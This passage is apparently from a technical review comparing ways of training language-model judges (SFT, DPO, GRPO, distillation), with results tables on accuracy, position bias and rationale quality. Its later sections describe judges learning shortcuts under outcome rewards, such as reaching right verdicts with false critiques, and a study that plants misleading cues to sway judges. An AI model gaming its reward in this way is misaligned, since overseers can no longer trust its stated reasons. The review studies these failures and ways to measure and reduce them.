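| DPO on correct and wrong judgments | 46.57 | 38.84 |
| GRPO | 52.00 | 41.34 |

DPO beat SFT by 3.7 points on JudgeBench and 5.9 on ReasoningJudgeBench, which suggests that the wrong judgments were useful. The lower learning rate may also explain some of the difference, since the peak rate for DPO was 0.0000005, a twentieth of the rate for SFT. SFT had damaged this judge, and smaller updates would probably have done less damage with either loss. An SFT run at the lower rate would show how much of the difference comes from the wrong judgments.

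GRPO then beat DPO by 5.4 and 2.5 points. The second gap is uncertain, because one of the GRPO runs on duplicated data also scored 38.84 on ReasoningJudgeBench. The comparison also changes two things at once, since GRPO's judgments were fresh and came from the judge itself instead of Llama. The change of source could matter a lot, because a Llama mistake that the judge would never make already has a very low probability, and lowering it further teaches the judge little. DPO on CompassJudger's own mistakes would have separated the two effects.

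### Adding the ingredients one by one

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the ingredients separately. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 707 difficult pairs with rationales from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained these models further on HelpSteer2-Preference in several ways, with the 707 examples mixed in.

To build the DPO pairs, Huang and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to write a rationale for any verdict it was given. When the judge's verdict was correct, the critic argued for the wrong answer, and its text became the rejected judgment. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the critic argued for the right answer, and its text became the preferred judgment. A separate arm used only the correct judgments from this collection. Huang and colleagues call this arm rejection sampling, although the critic wrote some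 of its text.

| RewardBench average | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| SFT on the 707 rationales | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Answer-only SFT | 54.6 | 83.5 |
| Correct judgments only | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO without an SFT term | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Adding the wrong judgments raised the Llama score by 8.4 points and the Qwen score by 3.5. Switching to GRPO raised them by another 0.9 and 2.0 points, respectively. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 0.9-point gain could easily be due to chance. Adding wrong judgments therefore seems to have mattered more than fresh sampling, as one would expect with fixed data.

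The Qwen score for correct judgments may be wrong. It and its four category scores are identical to those of another Qwen judge, trained with an older RL algorithm called PPO, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The Llama results don't have this problem, and a second dataset supports them. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences from Anthropic, the Llama judge scored 72.2 with correct judgments only and 77.3 after one round of DPO.

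The Llama judge performed slightly worse after training on only correct judgments than it had after training on the 707 rationales. DeepSeek-GRM, by contrast, gained as much from SFT on filtered judgments as from RL, perhaps because its developers had also removed the easiest questions.

Repeating DPO with new judgments is a step towards GRPO, because each round uses text from a more recent judge. On HelpSteer2-Preference, repetition did not improve the score, which was 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2 after one, two and three rounds. On HH-RLHF, the score rose from 77.3 to 78.4 and then 78.9. The best Llama result on that dataset was 81.1, which must come from online RL because it is higher than the score from any DPO round. The two extra rounds therefore closed less than half of the gap between the first DPO round and the best result.

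Training on newly sampled judgments does not guarantee improvement, however. PPO also does this, but it relies on a separate model to estimate how good each partial judgment is. PPO lowered the Llama judge's score from 76.5 before RL to 73.2. Huang and colleagues say the extra model made training unstable.

Penalizing malformed judgments also made a larger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The GRPO reward subtracts 0.5 for a malformed judgment. Without that penalty, the Qwen judge's score fell from 85.3 to 81.6, below the DPO judge's, and a 32B version's score fell from 90.5 to 79.4. The researchers compared several such reward settings on RewardBench itself and reported the best, which gives GRPO a small advantage in the table.

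Answer-only SFT, which uses no rationales from the critic or the judge, scored 83.5 with Qwen, level with DPO and within two points of GRPO. With Llama it scored 54.6, and its accuracy on safety and reasoning questions was below the 50% expected from guessing. The Llama run evidently failed, so its result is weak evidence about answer-only SFT in general.

The initial 707 rationales improved the Llama judge's score more than switching from DPO to GRPO did. Without the rationales, the judge scored 79.1 with DPO and 80.8 with GRPO. Including them raised those scores by 4.1 and 3.3 points, respectively.

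### A teacher that scores every token

Rejection sampling, DPO and outcome RL all weight a judgment as a whole. On-policy distillation gives each token its own weight. The student judge writes a judgment, and a teacher model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. If $q$ is the teacher's probability, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$a_t = \log q(o_t \mid x, y_A, y_B, o_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, y_A, y_B, o_{<t})$$

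Training raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the teacher than under the student, and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose a judgment of the calendar question from the first section contains the false statement that March has 30 days. The student might have given "30" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.02. The token's advantage is then $\log(0.02/0.40) \approx -3.0$. Outcome RL would have reinforced the same token if the verdict had been right despite the error.

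Averaged over the student's own text, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid o_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Rationale SFT trains the student on text written by the teacher, so the student learns to continue good judgments but not to recover from its own errors. On-policy distillation trains the student on text it generates itself, including its errors. The distillation step doesn't need preference labels, so the student will copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

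In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied this to judges. They used GRPO to train three teachers, one each for maths, code and safety, then distilled all three into one student that started from the same untrained model. They mainly compared the student with a judge trained by GRPO on all three subjects together. Both methods used the same pool of 74,086 pairs.

| Average over 16 test sets | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
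|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| GRPO on mixed subjects | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| The three teachers, each on its own subject | 77.4 | 75.1 |

Distillation beat mixed GRPO by 4.0 and 3.3 points (the paper's headline figures, 5.55% and 4.60%, are the relative gains). Everything the teachers had learned about preferences came from outcome RL, so this result doesn't show that imitation is better than RL.

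The method mainly addresses interference between subjects. When Su and colleagues trained the R1-distilled model on maths alone, its safety accuracy on RewardBench fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Using separate teachers avoids this interference. With Qwen2.5, the teachers scored 6.0 points higher than mixed GRPO, and the student kept about two thirds of that lead.

Much of the student's lead may also come from two additions to plain on-policy distillation. The first reweights the loss to give each subject equal influence, because maths judgments are long and made up 63% of the generated text. The second shows each teacher a short list of criteria for its subject, which the student never sees. On 12 of the test sets, the full method scored 79.5 with the R1-distilled model and mixed GRPO averaged 76.2. Removing the reweighting lowered the full method's score by 1.9 points, and removing the criteria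 lowered it by 1.7. If the two effects are additive, plain on-policy distillation would score about 75.9, no better than mixed GRPO.

Distillation also required more training, because each of the three teachers first needed its own GRPO run. The comparison doesn't include a judge trained by ordinary SFT on the teachers' written judgments, which would have shown how much the student gains from training on its own text.

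### A judge as its own teacher

Hong and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation, which needs no separate teacher. The teacher is the judge itself, with a human annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of the preference added to its prompt. The student writes a judgment without seeing this explanation, and training makes its predictions more like the teacher's.

They found that some positions in the text were more useful for training than others. At each position they measured the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next, and calculated

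$$\Delta H_t = H(\text{student}) - H(\text{teacher})$$

A positive value means that the explanation made the teacher more certain. In one example, the annotator had written that an answer "correctly includes" something, and the teacher gave "Correctness" a 97% probability as the next criterion. A negative value means that the explanation made the teacher less certain. In a story-writing example, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 83%, while the teacher, whose input included a comment about verifiable facts, spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

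Hong and colleagues suspect that positions with high $\Delta H_t$ teach the judge to memorise particular words, so they trained on only the 30% of positions with the lowest $\Delta H_t$.

The RL baseline was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All the judges were trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. The last column averages the overall scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

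| Judge | RM-Bench chat | RewardBench 2 factuality | RewardBench 2 maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, outcome RL | 68.9 | 62.7 | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, all positions | 75.7 | 68.4 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected positions | 78.0 | 70.7 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, outcome RL | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, all positions | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, selected positions | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

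Self-distillation did better on questions where the judge has to decide what matters, and outcome RL did better on RewardBench 2's maths questions. A plausible explanation is that an annotator's comment can show the judge which criterion decided the case, while judging a maths pair mostly requires careful checking against an obvious criterion.

At 30B, self-distillation on all positions only tied with outcome RL, so the 2.2-point overall lead depends on selecting positions. When the researchers dropped 30%, 50% and 70% of positions, the overall scores were 80.6, 80.7 and 82.5, so nearly all of the gain appears at the 70% setting. If they chose that setting using these same scores, some of the lead is probably luck. Which 30% of positions they kept does seem to matter, since keeping those with the highest $\Delta H_t$ gave 79.2 and keeping a random 30% gave 79.6.

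The comparison gives self-distillation an advantage because the RL judge never used the annotators' explanations. These explanations also tend to reveal the preferred answer, so the teacher receives more information than the criterion alone. A comparison with RL after SFT on the same explanations would be fairer. Still, explanations alone don't guarantee a good judge, since the *Think-RM* judge trained with SFT on annotators' written reasons did poorly on RM-Bench. That judge used a different model and dataset, but the contrast suggests that applying the explanations to the judge's own text helps.

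Self-distillation also did better than outcome RL when the 30B judges chose between drafts. Another model wrote eight responses to each creative-writing prompt, and a judge picked one through knockout rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the picked responses with reference answers. The outcome RL judge's picks won 55.6% of these comparisons, against 61.2% for self-distillation on all positions and 63.2% for self-distillation on selected positions.

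## Robustness to answer order and unfamiliar material

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that judges favour one position most strongly when the two answers are close in quality. RL usually makes verdicts more consistent when the answers are swapped, but many of the verdicts it makes consistent are wrong in both orders. Rewarding consistency directly, or comparing judgments across the two orders during training, works better than rewarding correctness alone. Researchers know much less about how RL affects judges on unfamiliar questions and answers, because few experiments on such material include both SFT and RL arms.

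### Rewarding consistency directly

*J1* trained two 8B judges on the same pairs in both orders. One was rewarded for each correct verdict, as usual, and the other only when it was right in both orders. The table compares them with the untrained model and with EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same pairs with DPO. PPE Correctness is the part of PPE with checkable answers.

| Test and judge | Flips | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Right in neither |
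|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, untrained | 44.1% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| PPE Correctness, DPO | 25.7% | 37.3% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| PPE Correctness, correctness reward | 36.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| PPE Correctness, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| JudgeBench, untrained | 37.4% | 32.3% | 45.1% | 22.6% |
| JudgeBench, DPO | 30.5% | 30.3% | 40.4% | 29.3% |
| JudgeBench, correctness reward | 27.7% | 42.0% | 30.5% | 27.5% |
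| JudgeBench, consistency reward | 26.0% | 45.4% | 26.1% | 28.5% |

The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The other two follow from the judge's accuracy in each order, which the paper also gives:

$$\text{right in only one} = \text{acc}_1 + \text{acc}_2 - 2 \times (\text{right in both})$$

If every run ended in a readable verdict, this share would equal the share of flips. For the DPO judge, it is 5 points higher on PPE Correctness and 10 points higher on JudgeBench, most likely because some outputs had no readable verdict and the flip count excluded those pairs. DPO's low flip rate on PPE Correctness therefore makes the judge look steadier than it was. For the judge with the consistency reward, the two figures agree to within 0.1 points, so it almost always gave a readable verdict.

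On PPE Correctness, the consistency reward raised consistent accuracy by 4.8 points over the correctness reward, or about 600 of 12,700 pairs, which is far too many to be explained by the choice of questions. But average accuracy in a single order fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. The share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order fell by 10.6 points, and slightly more than half of those became pairs it got right in neither order. The reward made the judge more consistent but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose by 12 pairs, which could be chance.

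These results support rewarding consistency directly if consistency is the goal. They don't show that RL in general makes judges more consistent than DPO, because the judge trained with only the correctness reward flipped its verdicts more often than the DPO judge on one test and less often on the other. *J1* has no SFT arm, so it can't show how RL compares with SFT.

Training the judge on both orders of each pair did little by itself to make its verdicts consistent. A version trained on each pair in one random order changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 36.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, almost exactly the same rate as the version trained on both orders. It flipped more often on JudgeBench, 32.9% against 27.7%, but PPE Correctness is about 36 times larger and deserves more weight.

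Testing only one answer order can also be misleading on JudgeBench. The untrained model scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, while the judge trained with the correctness reward scored 63.1% and 51.4%. A researcher who ran only the first order would have concluded that RL made the judge worse.

A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids position bias. The team trained such a judge on the same pairs and rewarded it when the better answer got the higher score. It gave both answers the same score on 9.4% of PPE Correctness pairs. Its consistent accuracy was 53.8%, about 10 points above the best pairwise 8B judge. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy was 58.5%, level with the pairwise judges when they saw the answers in only one order. It was no better at identifying the right answer, so its higher consistent accuracy came from the absence of position bias.

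Later work also trains for consistency. *ConsistRM* (2026) used consistency-aware self-training to raise a consistency score on RewardBench and JudgeBench by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a baseline called "vanilla RFT". (Papers use RFT for both reinforcement fine-tuning and rejection sampling fine-tuning.) *MJ1* (2026) applies a consistency reward to a multimodal judge after an SFT stage. It adds a version with the answers swapped for each of the 32 judgments in a group, then computes advantages over all 64 together.

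### Comparing judgments across both orders

Ordinary GRPO can't correct a judge that always picks the first answer. Every judgment in a group is right when the correct answer comes first and wrong when it comes second, so the rewards within each group are identical and the judge learns nothing. A reward for being right in both orders doesn't help either, because every judgment would earn zero.

Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm for this problem, which they call equivalent initial state GRPO. For each training pair, the judge writes 16 judgments with the correct answer first and 16 with it second. The algorithm compares each judgment with the 16 from the same order, as ordinary GRPO would, and also with all 32. It then adds the two advantages:

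$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(\text{all 32})}{\text{std}(\text{all 32})} + \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(\text{same order})}{\text{std}(\text{same order})}$$

Suppose a judge favours the first answer, so that it is right 14 times out of 16 when the correct answer comes first but only 4 out of 16 when it comes second. The advantages, excluding the format reward, are as follows.

| Correct answer is | Verdict | Within order | Across orders | Total |
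|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | +0.38 | +0.88 | +1.26 |
| First | Wrong | −2.65 | −1.13 | −3.78 |
| Second | Right | +1.73 | +0.88 | +2.61 |
| Second | Wrong | −0.58 | −1.13 | −1.71 |

When the correct answer comes second, a wrong verdict gets about three times the penalty it would under ordinary GRPO. The method splits the usual 32 judgments between the two orders, so it needs no extra ones.

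Xu and colleagues compared it with their ordinary GRPO runs on balanced and duplicated data. "Same answer" below is the share of pairs whose verdict didn't flip.

| CompassJudger-7B | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, same answer | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.14 | 68.86 | 37.69 | 68.58 |
| GRPO, balanced | 52.00 | 73.43 | 41.34 | 75.52 |
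| GRPO, duplicated, twice the training time | 51.71 | 77.71 | 42.01 | 77.95 |
| Across-order advantage only | 49.14 | 69.43 | 37.96 | 68.58 |
| Both advantages | 56.86 | 81.14 | 45.04 | 80.51 |

The full method got 17 more JudgeBench pairs right than balanced GRPO did. That difference is significant by McNemar's test unless the two judges disagreed on more than about 66 pairs. The 55-pair lead on ReasoningJudgeBench is less likely to be due to chance. Again, most of the improvement comes from the judge giving the same verdict more often when the answers are swapped. When each pair is judged in only one order, the full method's accuracy works out to 66.3% on JudgeBench and 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench, about a point above balanced GRPO on each. This experiment does include SFT on the same pairs, which made the judge less consistent than it was before training.

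The reason the method works is less clear. Xu and colleagues argue that the across-order advantage teaches the judge to treat the two orders as equivalent. But within one order, comparing a judgment with all 32 judgments instead of the 16 in its own order shifts every reward by a constant, which doesn't change the average update when the judgments are freshly sampled. If the judge always picks the first answer, every judgment in one order gets +1 and every judgment in the other gets −1, and on average neither changes the judge. This is consistent with the across-order advantage failing on its own, but it doesn't explain why the combination succeeds. The combination also changes how much weight each pair gets, and it adds noise that might help the judge explore.

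Random variation between training runs may also have contributed to the full method's lead. With 16, 24, 32 and 64 judgments per pair, it scored 40.93, 40.66, 45.04 and 44.71 on ReasoningJudgeBench. At 16 and 24 it did no better than balanced GRPO with 32. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger groups give a stronger contrast between the orders, but the jump of more than 4 points between 24 and 32, followed by no further gain, could also come from one or two unusually good runs. Repeating the main comparison with several random seeds would show how much of the lead is due to chance.

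### Chat judging after training on reasoning

The J4R training pairs came from mathematics and logical reading, so chat was unfamiliar material. Xu and colleagues tested their judges on HHH (helpfulness and safety), LFQA (long answers to open questions) and InstruSum (summaries that follow instructions).

| Judge | HHH | LFQA | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B before RL | 83.26 | 70.00 | 64.23 |
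| CompassJudger-7B after RL | 77.83 | 67.69 | 66.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before RL | 72.40 | 50.77 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL | 76.47 | 62.69 | 60.83 |

RL lowered CompassJudger's scores on the two chat tests, HHH and LFQA, and raised its score on the summary test, InstruSum. The percentages fit test sets of 221, 260 and 411 pairs, so the losses are about 12 pairs on HHH and 6 on LFQA. The HHH loss may be real, but the LFQA loss could easily be chance. Qwen's gains of 31 pairs on LFQA and 37 on InstruSum are much stronger evidence of a real change.

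The difference between the two models makes sense because CompassJudger had already learned to judge chat and could lose some of that skill, while Qwen had no training as a judge and could gain from almost any practice. After RL, they were less than two points apart on HHH. A developer who starts from a trained judge should probably mix some chat pairs into the reasoning data.

Xu and colleagues didn't run their SFT judge on these tests. SFT on the same data might have reduced chat accuracy more than RL did, especially since SFT also made the judge worse on reasoning, but nobody has measured this.

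### Stronger writers and new questions

Judges often have to assess answers from models that didn't exist when the judges were trained. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Olympiad-style maths problems, using answers from a weak and a strong group of models. The weak group solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the strong group 42% to 50%. Each pair held a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so the judge couldn't identify the correct answer by recognising a stronger model's style.

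The judges were trained on GPT-4o rationales with SFT, DPO, or both losses together. The training data included only pairs for which GPT-4o had produced both a correct and an incorrect judgment, so all arms had the same inputs. No arm used outcome RL. The consistent accuracies for Ministral-8B show the main pattern.

| Ministral-8B | Trained on weak writers, tested on weak | Trained on weak writers, tested on strong | Trained on strong writers, questions seen in training | Trained on strong writers, new questions |
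|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 29.1 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| SFT and DPO together | 56.7 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 60.9 |

(The answers were new in every column, including the one with familiar questions.)

Every judge trained on weak writers' answers did worse on strong writers' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges generalise poorly to newer models. But the untrained Ministral model lost 4.7 points between the two sets, more than any trained Ministral judge. This weakens their conclusion, because the untrained model had no training that could have gone out of date. Strong writers' mistakes are probably harder to spot. With Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained model lost 3.0 points and the trained judges lost 3.2 to 5.5, so training on old answers may have added a little to the drop.

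Their evidence for retraining is better. Judges trained on strong writers always did better on strong answers than judges trained on weak writers, by 0.3 to 2.0 points for SFT and 4.3 to 7.0 for DPO. But a developer may not need to retrain from scratch. When the researchers gave the old DPO judges one further pass on strong answers, retraining from scratch had no advantage over this for Ministral-8B and an advantage of only 0.7 points for a 24B Mistral model.

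SFT usually had the smallest drop in accuracy on new questions, and Singh and colleagues describe it as the method that generalises best. But the Ministral SFT judge gained only about 15 points over the untrained model on both familiar and new questions, while the DPO judge gained 36 on familiar questions and 30 on new ones. The SFT judge was still 15 points less accurate than the DPO judge on new questions, so its smaller drop is a poor reason to choose it.

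When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on strong writers, its SFT judge scored 42.2 on new questions, its DPO judge 40.9, and the judge trained with both losses 59.3. The advantage of DPO over SFT therefore depends heavily on the starting model, while combining the two losses worked well for both models.

A high learning rate is one possible reason SFT damaged the J4R judge. Singh and colleagues tried four learning rates and found that 0.0000025, a quarter of the rate Xu and colleagues used, consistently worked best. At that rate, SFT improved both 8B models by more than 10 points. Singh and colleagues also used a stronger teacher and starting models that weren't already trained as judges, which could also explain the difference in results.

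### Contradictions across a set of answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Sage, a test that measures a judge's consistency without requiring known correct answers. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may call a tie. The instability score is the share of pairs where the two verdicts don't match. A second score counts how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking, which detects a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

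In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, so they are similar in quality. Feng and colleagues ran the JudgeLRM judges, which were trained with GRPO, and the Qwen models those judges started from.

| Hard version of Sage | Instability, 3B | Verdicts to change, 3B | Instability, 7B | Verdicts to change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.687 | 11.2 | 0.815 | 12.4 |
| JudgeLRM | 0.757 | 11.5 | 0.643 | 10.3 |
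| M-Prometheus | 0.490 | 7.7 | 0.528 | 8.2 |

GRPO made the 7B judge more stable when the answer order changed, but made the 3B judge less stable. Both scored poorly. A judge that picked a win, loss or tie at random would have an instability of 0.667, and JudgeLRM-7B was only slightly more stable. Graduate students scored 0.332 on a sample of the questions, even though different people judged the two orders.

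The effect of GRPO also depended on the subject. On mathematics, the 7B judge's instability fell from 0.712 to 0.404, but on factual questions it fell only from 0.847 to 0.765. The 3B judge's instability stayed about the same on mathematics and rose from 0.758 to 0.909 on factual questions. Feng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model overfitted to biases in its training data. That is plausible, but they tested only one judge of each size, so it is hard to tell an effect of size from a bad training run.

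M-Prometheus, another family of judges fine-tuned from the same starting models, was much steadier, but its training data was different, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. The JudgeLRM researchers trained matched SFT judges for their own experiments, and running those through Sage would be cheap. Feng and colleagues put a full run at less than $7 with an inexpensive commercial model.

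Judges also became more consistent without training when they wrote their criteria once per question and used them for every pair. This reduced instability by 16.1%, so part of the inconsistency evidently comes from judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next.

### Length, style and planted cues

The overall RM-Bench scores from *RM-R1* and *Think-RM* don't isolate the pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so they can't show whether RL reduced style bias.

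*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has a more suitable design. It measures how sensitive judges are to biases inserted into the material they read, and compares five versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one with no further training, one with SFT only, one with GRPO only, one with SFT followed by GRPO, and one with both stages but without the training examples designed to counter bias. SFT alone reduced sensitivity only slightly. GRPO produced most of the improvement, and it worked better after SFT than on its own.

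This is the clearest evidence that RL can make a judge more robust than SFT does, but the SFT stage was a short preparation for RL that mainly taught the output format and a basic way of reasoning. A longer SFT run on the bias examples might have done much better. Removing those examples roughly doubled the final judge's sensitivity, so running GRPO on ordinary preference pairs may not give the same protection.

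General reasoning models provide some evidence of how longer reasoning affects robustness, although they weren't trained specifically as judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) falsely told models that most people preferred the wrong answer. Across four preference datasets, this reduced accuracy by an average of about 21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 33 for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the long reasoning. The paper describes reasoning models as more vulnerable to this pressure, but in this comparison the reasoning model lost less accuracy. GPT-4o, which also lacks long reasoning, lost only 7 points, so long reasoning isn't the only protection.

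The two DeepSeek models also favoured whichever answer came second. The gap between their accuracy in the two positions averaged 11 points for R1 and 35 for V3. But reasoning brought its own weakness, because reasoning models became more likely to choose the second answer when the researchers inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two.

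## What outcome rewards do to the critique

Outcome RL can raise a judge's accuracy while its critiques get worse, because the reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest year. Answer A is Mercury, at 88 Earth days, and answer B is Venus, at 225. The judge might produce these two judgments:

> Mercury goes round the Sun in 88 days and Venus takes 225. Answer A is correct and answer B is wrong. Better answer: A

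> Both answers name the right planet, but answer A is shorter and easier to follow. Better answer: A

The second critique is false, yet both judgments earn a reward of 1.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put the problem in one line. If $r$ is the rationale, $v$ the verdict and $v^*$ the label, the expected reward for a pair is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(r,v) \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}[v = v^*]\big] = \pi_\theta(v^* \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

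The rationale doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so two equally accurate judges earn the same reward however different their reasons are.

Outcome rewards don't prevent critiques from getting worse, but this happens only if bad critiques lead to the right verdict at least as often as good ones. Suppose a small judge checks the facts in half of its judgments and gets 70% of those right, because it makes mistakes while checking. In the other half, it praises the more detailed answer and gets 75% right. The average reward is 0.725 overall, slightly higher for praise and slightly lower for checking, so RL makes praise more common. If the judge eventually does nothing but praise the more detailed answer, its accuracy rises from 72.5% to 75%, even though it no longer checks facts.

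*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. It found almost no such cases on a set of maths problems. On human preference pairs, the critique didn't match the annotators' main points in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7B RM-R1 judge.

### Criteria that follow the verdict

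*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested a way to reward the steps before the verdict. The judge writes a list of criteria, picks the better answer on each one or marks a tie, and then gives its verdict. A large Qwen model wrote evaluations in this format for about 109,000 preference pairs. The researchers kept the evaluations whose verdict matched the label and used 20,000 of these for SFT.

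They also trained a separate 4B model, the probe, on 10,000 examples with one criterion each. The probe reads the two answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer does better on it. It never sees the judge's verdict and doesn't change during RL. If the judge writes $m$ criteria, with its own result $\ell_i$ on each and the probe's result $\ell_i^p$, the extra reward is

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i = \ell_i^p]$$

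A judge that awards every criterion to answer A and then picks A can receive the full outcome reward, but it loses part of the criterion reward wherever the probe's result is B or a tie. Training weighted the two rewards equally and added a small reward for format. It also included a self-distillation term, in which the teacher was a copy of the judge that was given a reference list of criteria.

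The RL stage used 5,000 other pairs, each of which the SFT judge had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. When Chen and colleagues left out the criterion reward, the outcome reward kept rising but agreement with the probe fell sharply. With the criterion reward, agreement held steady, as one would expect when the judge is rewarded for agreeing.

A fairer test uses human feedback from the HelpSteer3 validation set. Another Qwen model turned the annotators' comments into reference criteria. "Criteria match" below measures how closely the judge's criteria resemble those, and "criterion accuracy" is how often the judge picks the right answer on a criterion that matches. The RewardBench and RM-Bench scores are for the 4B judge.

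| Training | Verdict accuracy | Criteria match | Criterion accuracy | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 | 83.1 | 72.1 |
| SFT, then outcome RL | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 | 83.5 | 73.2 |
| With self-distillation | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 | 83.7 | 73.5 |
| With criterion reward | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 73.9 |
| With both | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 | 85.3 | 74.0 |

Outcome RL raised verdict accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered criterion accuracy by 4.3 points. The criterion reward more than reversed that loss but hardly improved the choice of criteria, which depended mostly on self-distillation.

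The benchmark gains are smaller. Outcome RL added 0.4 points on RewardBench, which could easily be chance, and 1.1 on RM-Bench. Using both additions added another 1.8 and 0.8 points. Neither addition alone added more than 0.4 points on RewardBench, so the larger gain with both may be partly due to chance. The probe also had to be trained to help. With an untrained 4B probe, the scores were 83.7 on RewardBench and 73.2 on RM-Bench, about the same as outcome RL without a probe.

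### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how many of the annotators' reasons a judge finds. GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, 4.4 per pair on average. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five, and another model scores how well each one matches a human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a vague remark can't cover several. If $S_k$ is the best total score for pair $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of human points, then

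$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one example, a user wanted short adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the answer that people preferred. o3's critique noted that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the four human points. o3-mini's critique praised the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and it matched none of the human points.

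Outcome RL lowered rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues then multiplied the outcome reward by a score for matching the human reasons, consistency rose to 0.372 and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

The combined reward also raised the 14B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, from 70.0% with outcome RL to 79.1%, a gain of 32 pairs. That gain would be significant under McNemar's test however the two judges' errors overlapped. But the combined reward used the annotators' written reasons and outcome RL did not, so the extra information may account for much of the gain. On 207 creative-writing pairs from other annotators, the combined reward mainly prevented a decline in consistency, which was 0.239 before training, 0.168 after outcome RL and 0.253 with the combined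 reward.

The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect some other goal, and these experiments provide no evidence of that. A judge that learned a shortcut would produce the same results.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter yes-or-no measure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled a reference rationale for each pair, then checked whether the judge had found the deciding factors. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that failed this check.

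| Judge and test set | Untrained | Outcome RL | RL that also rewards the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
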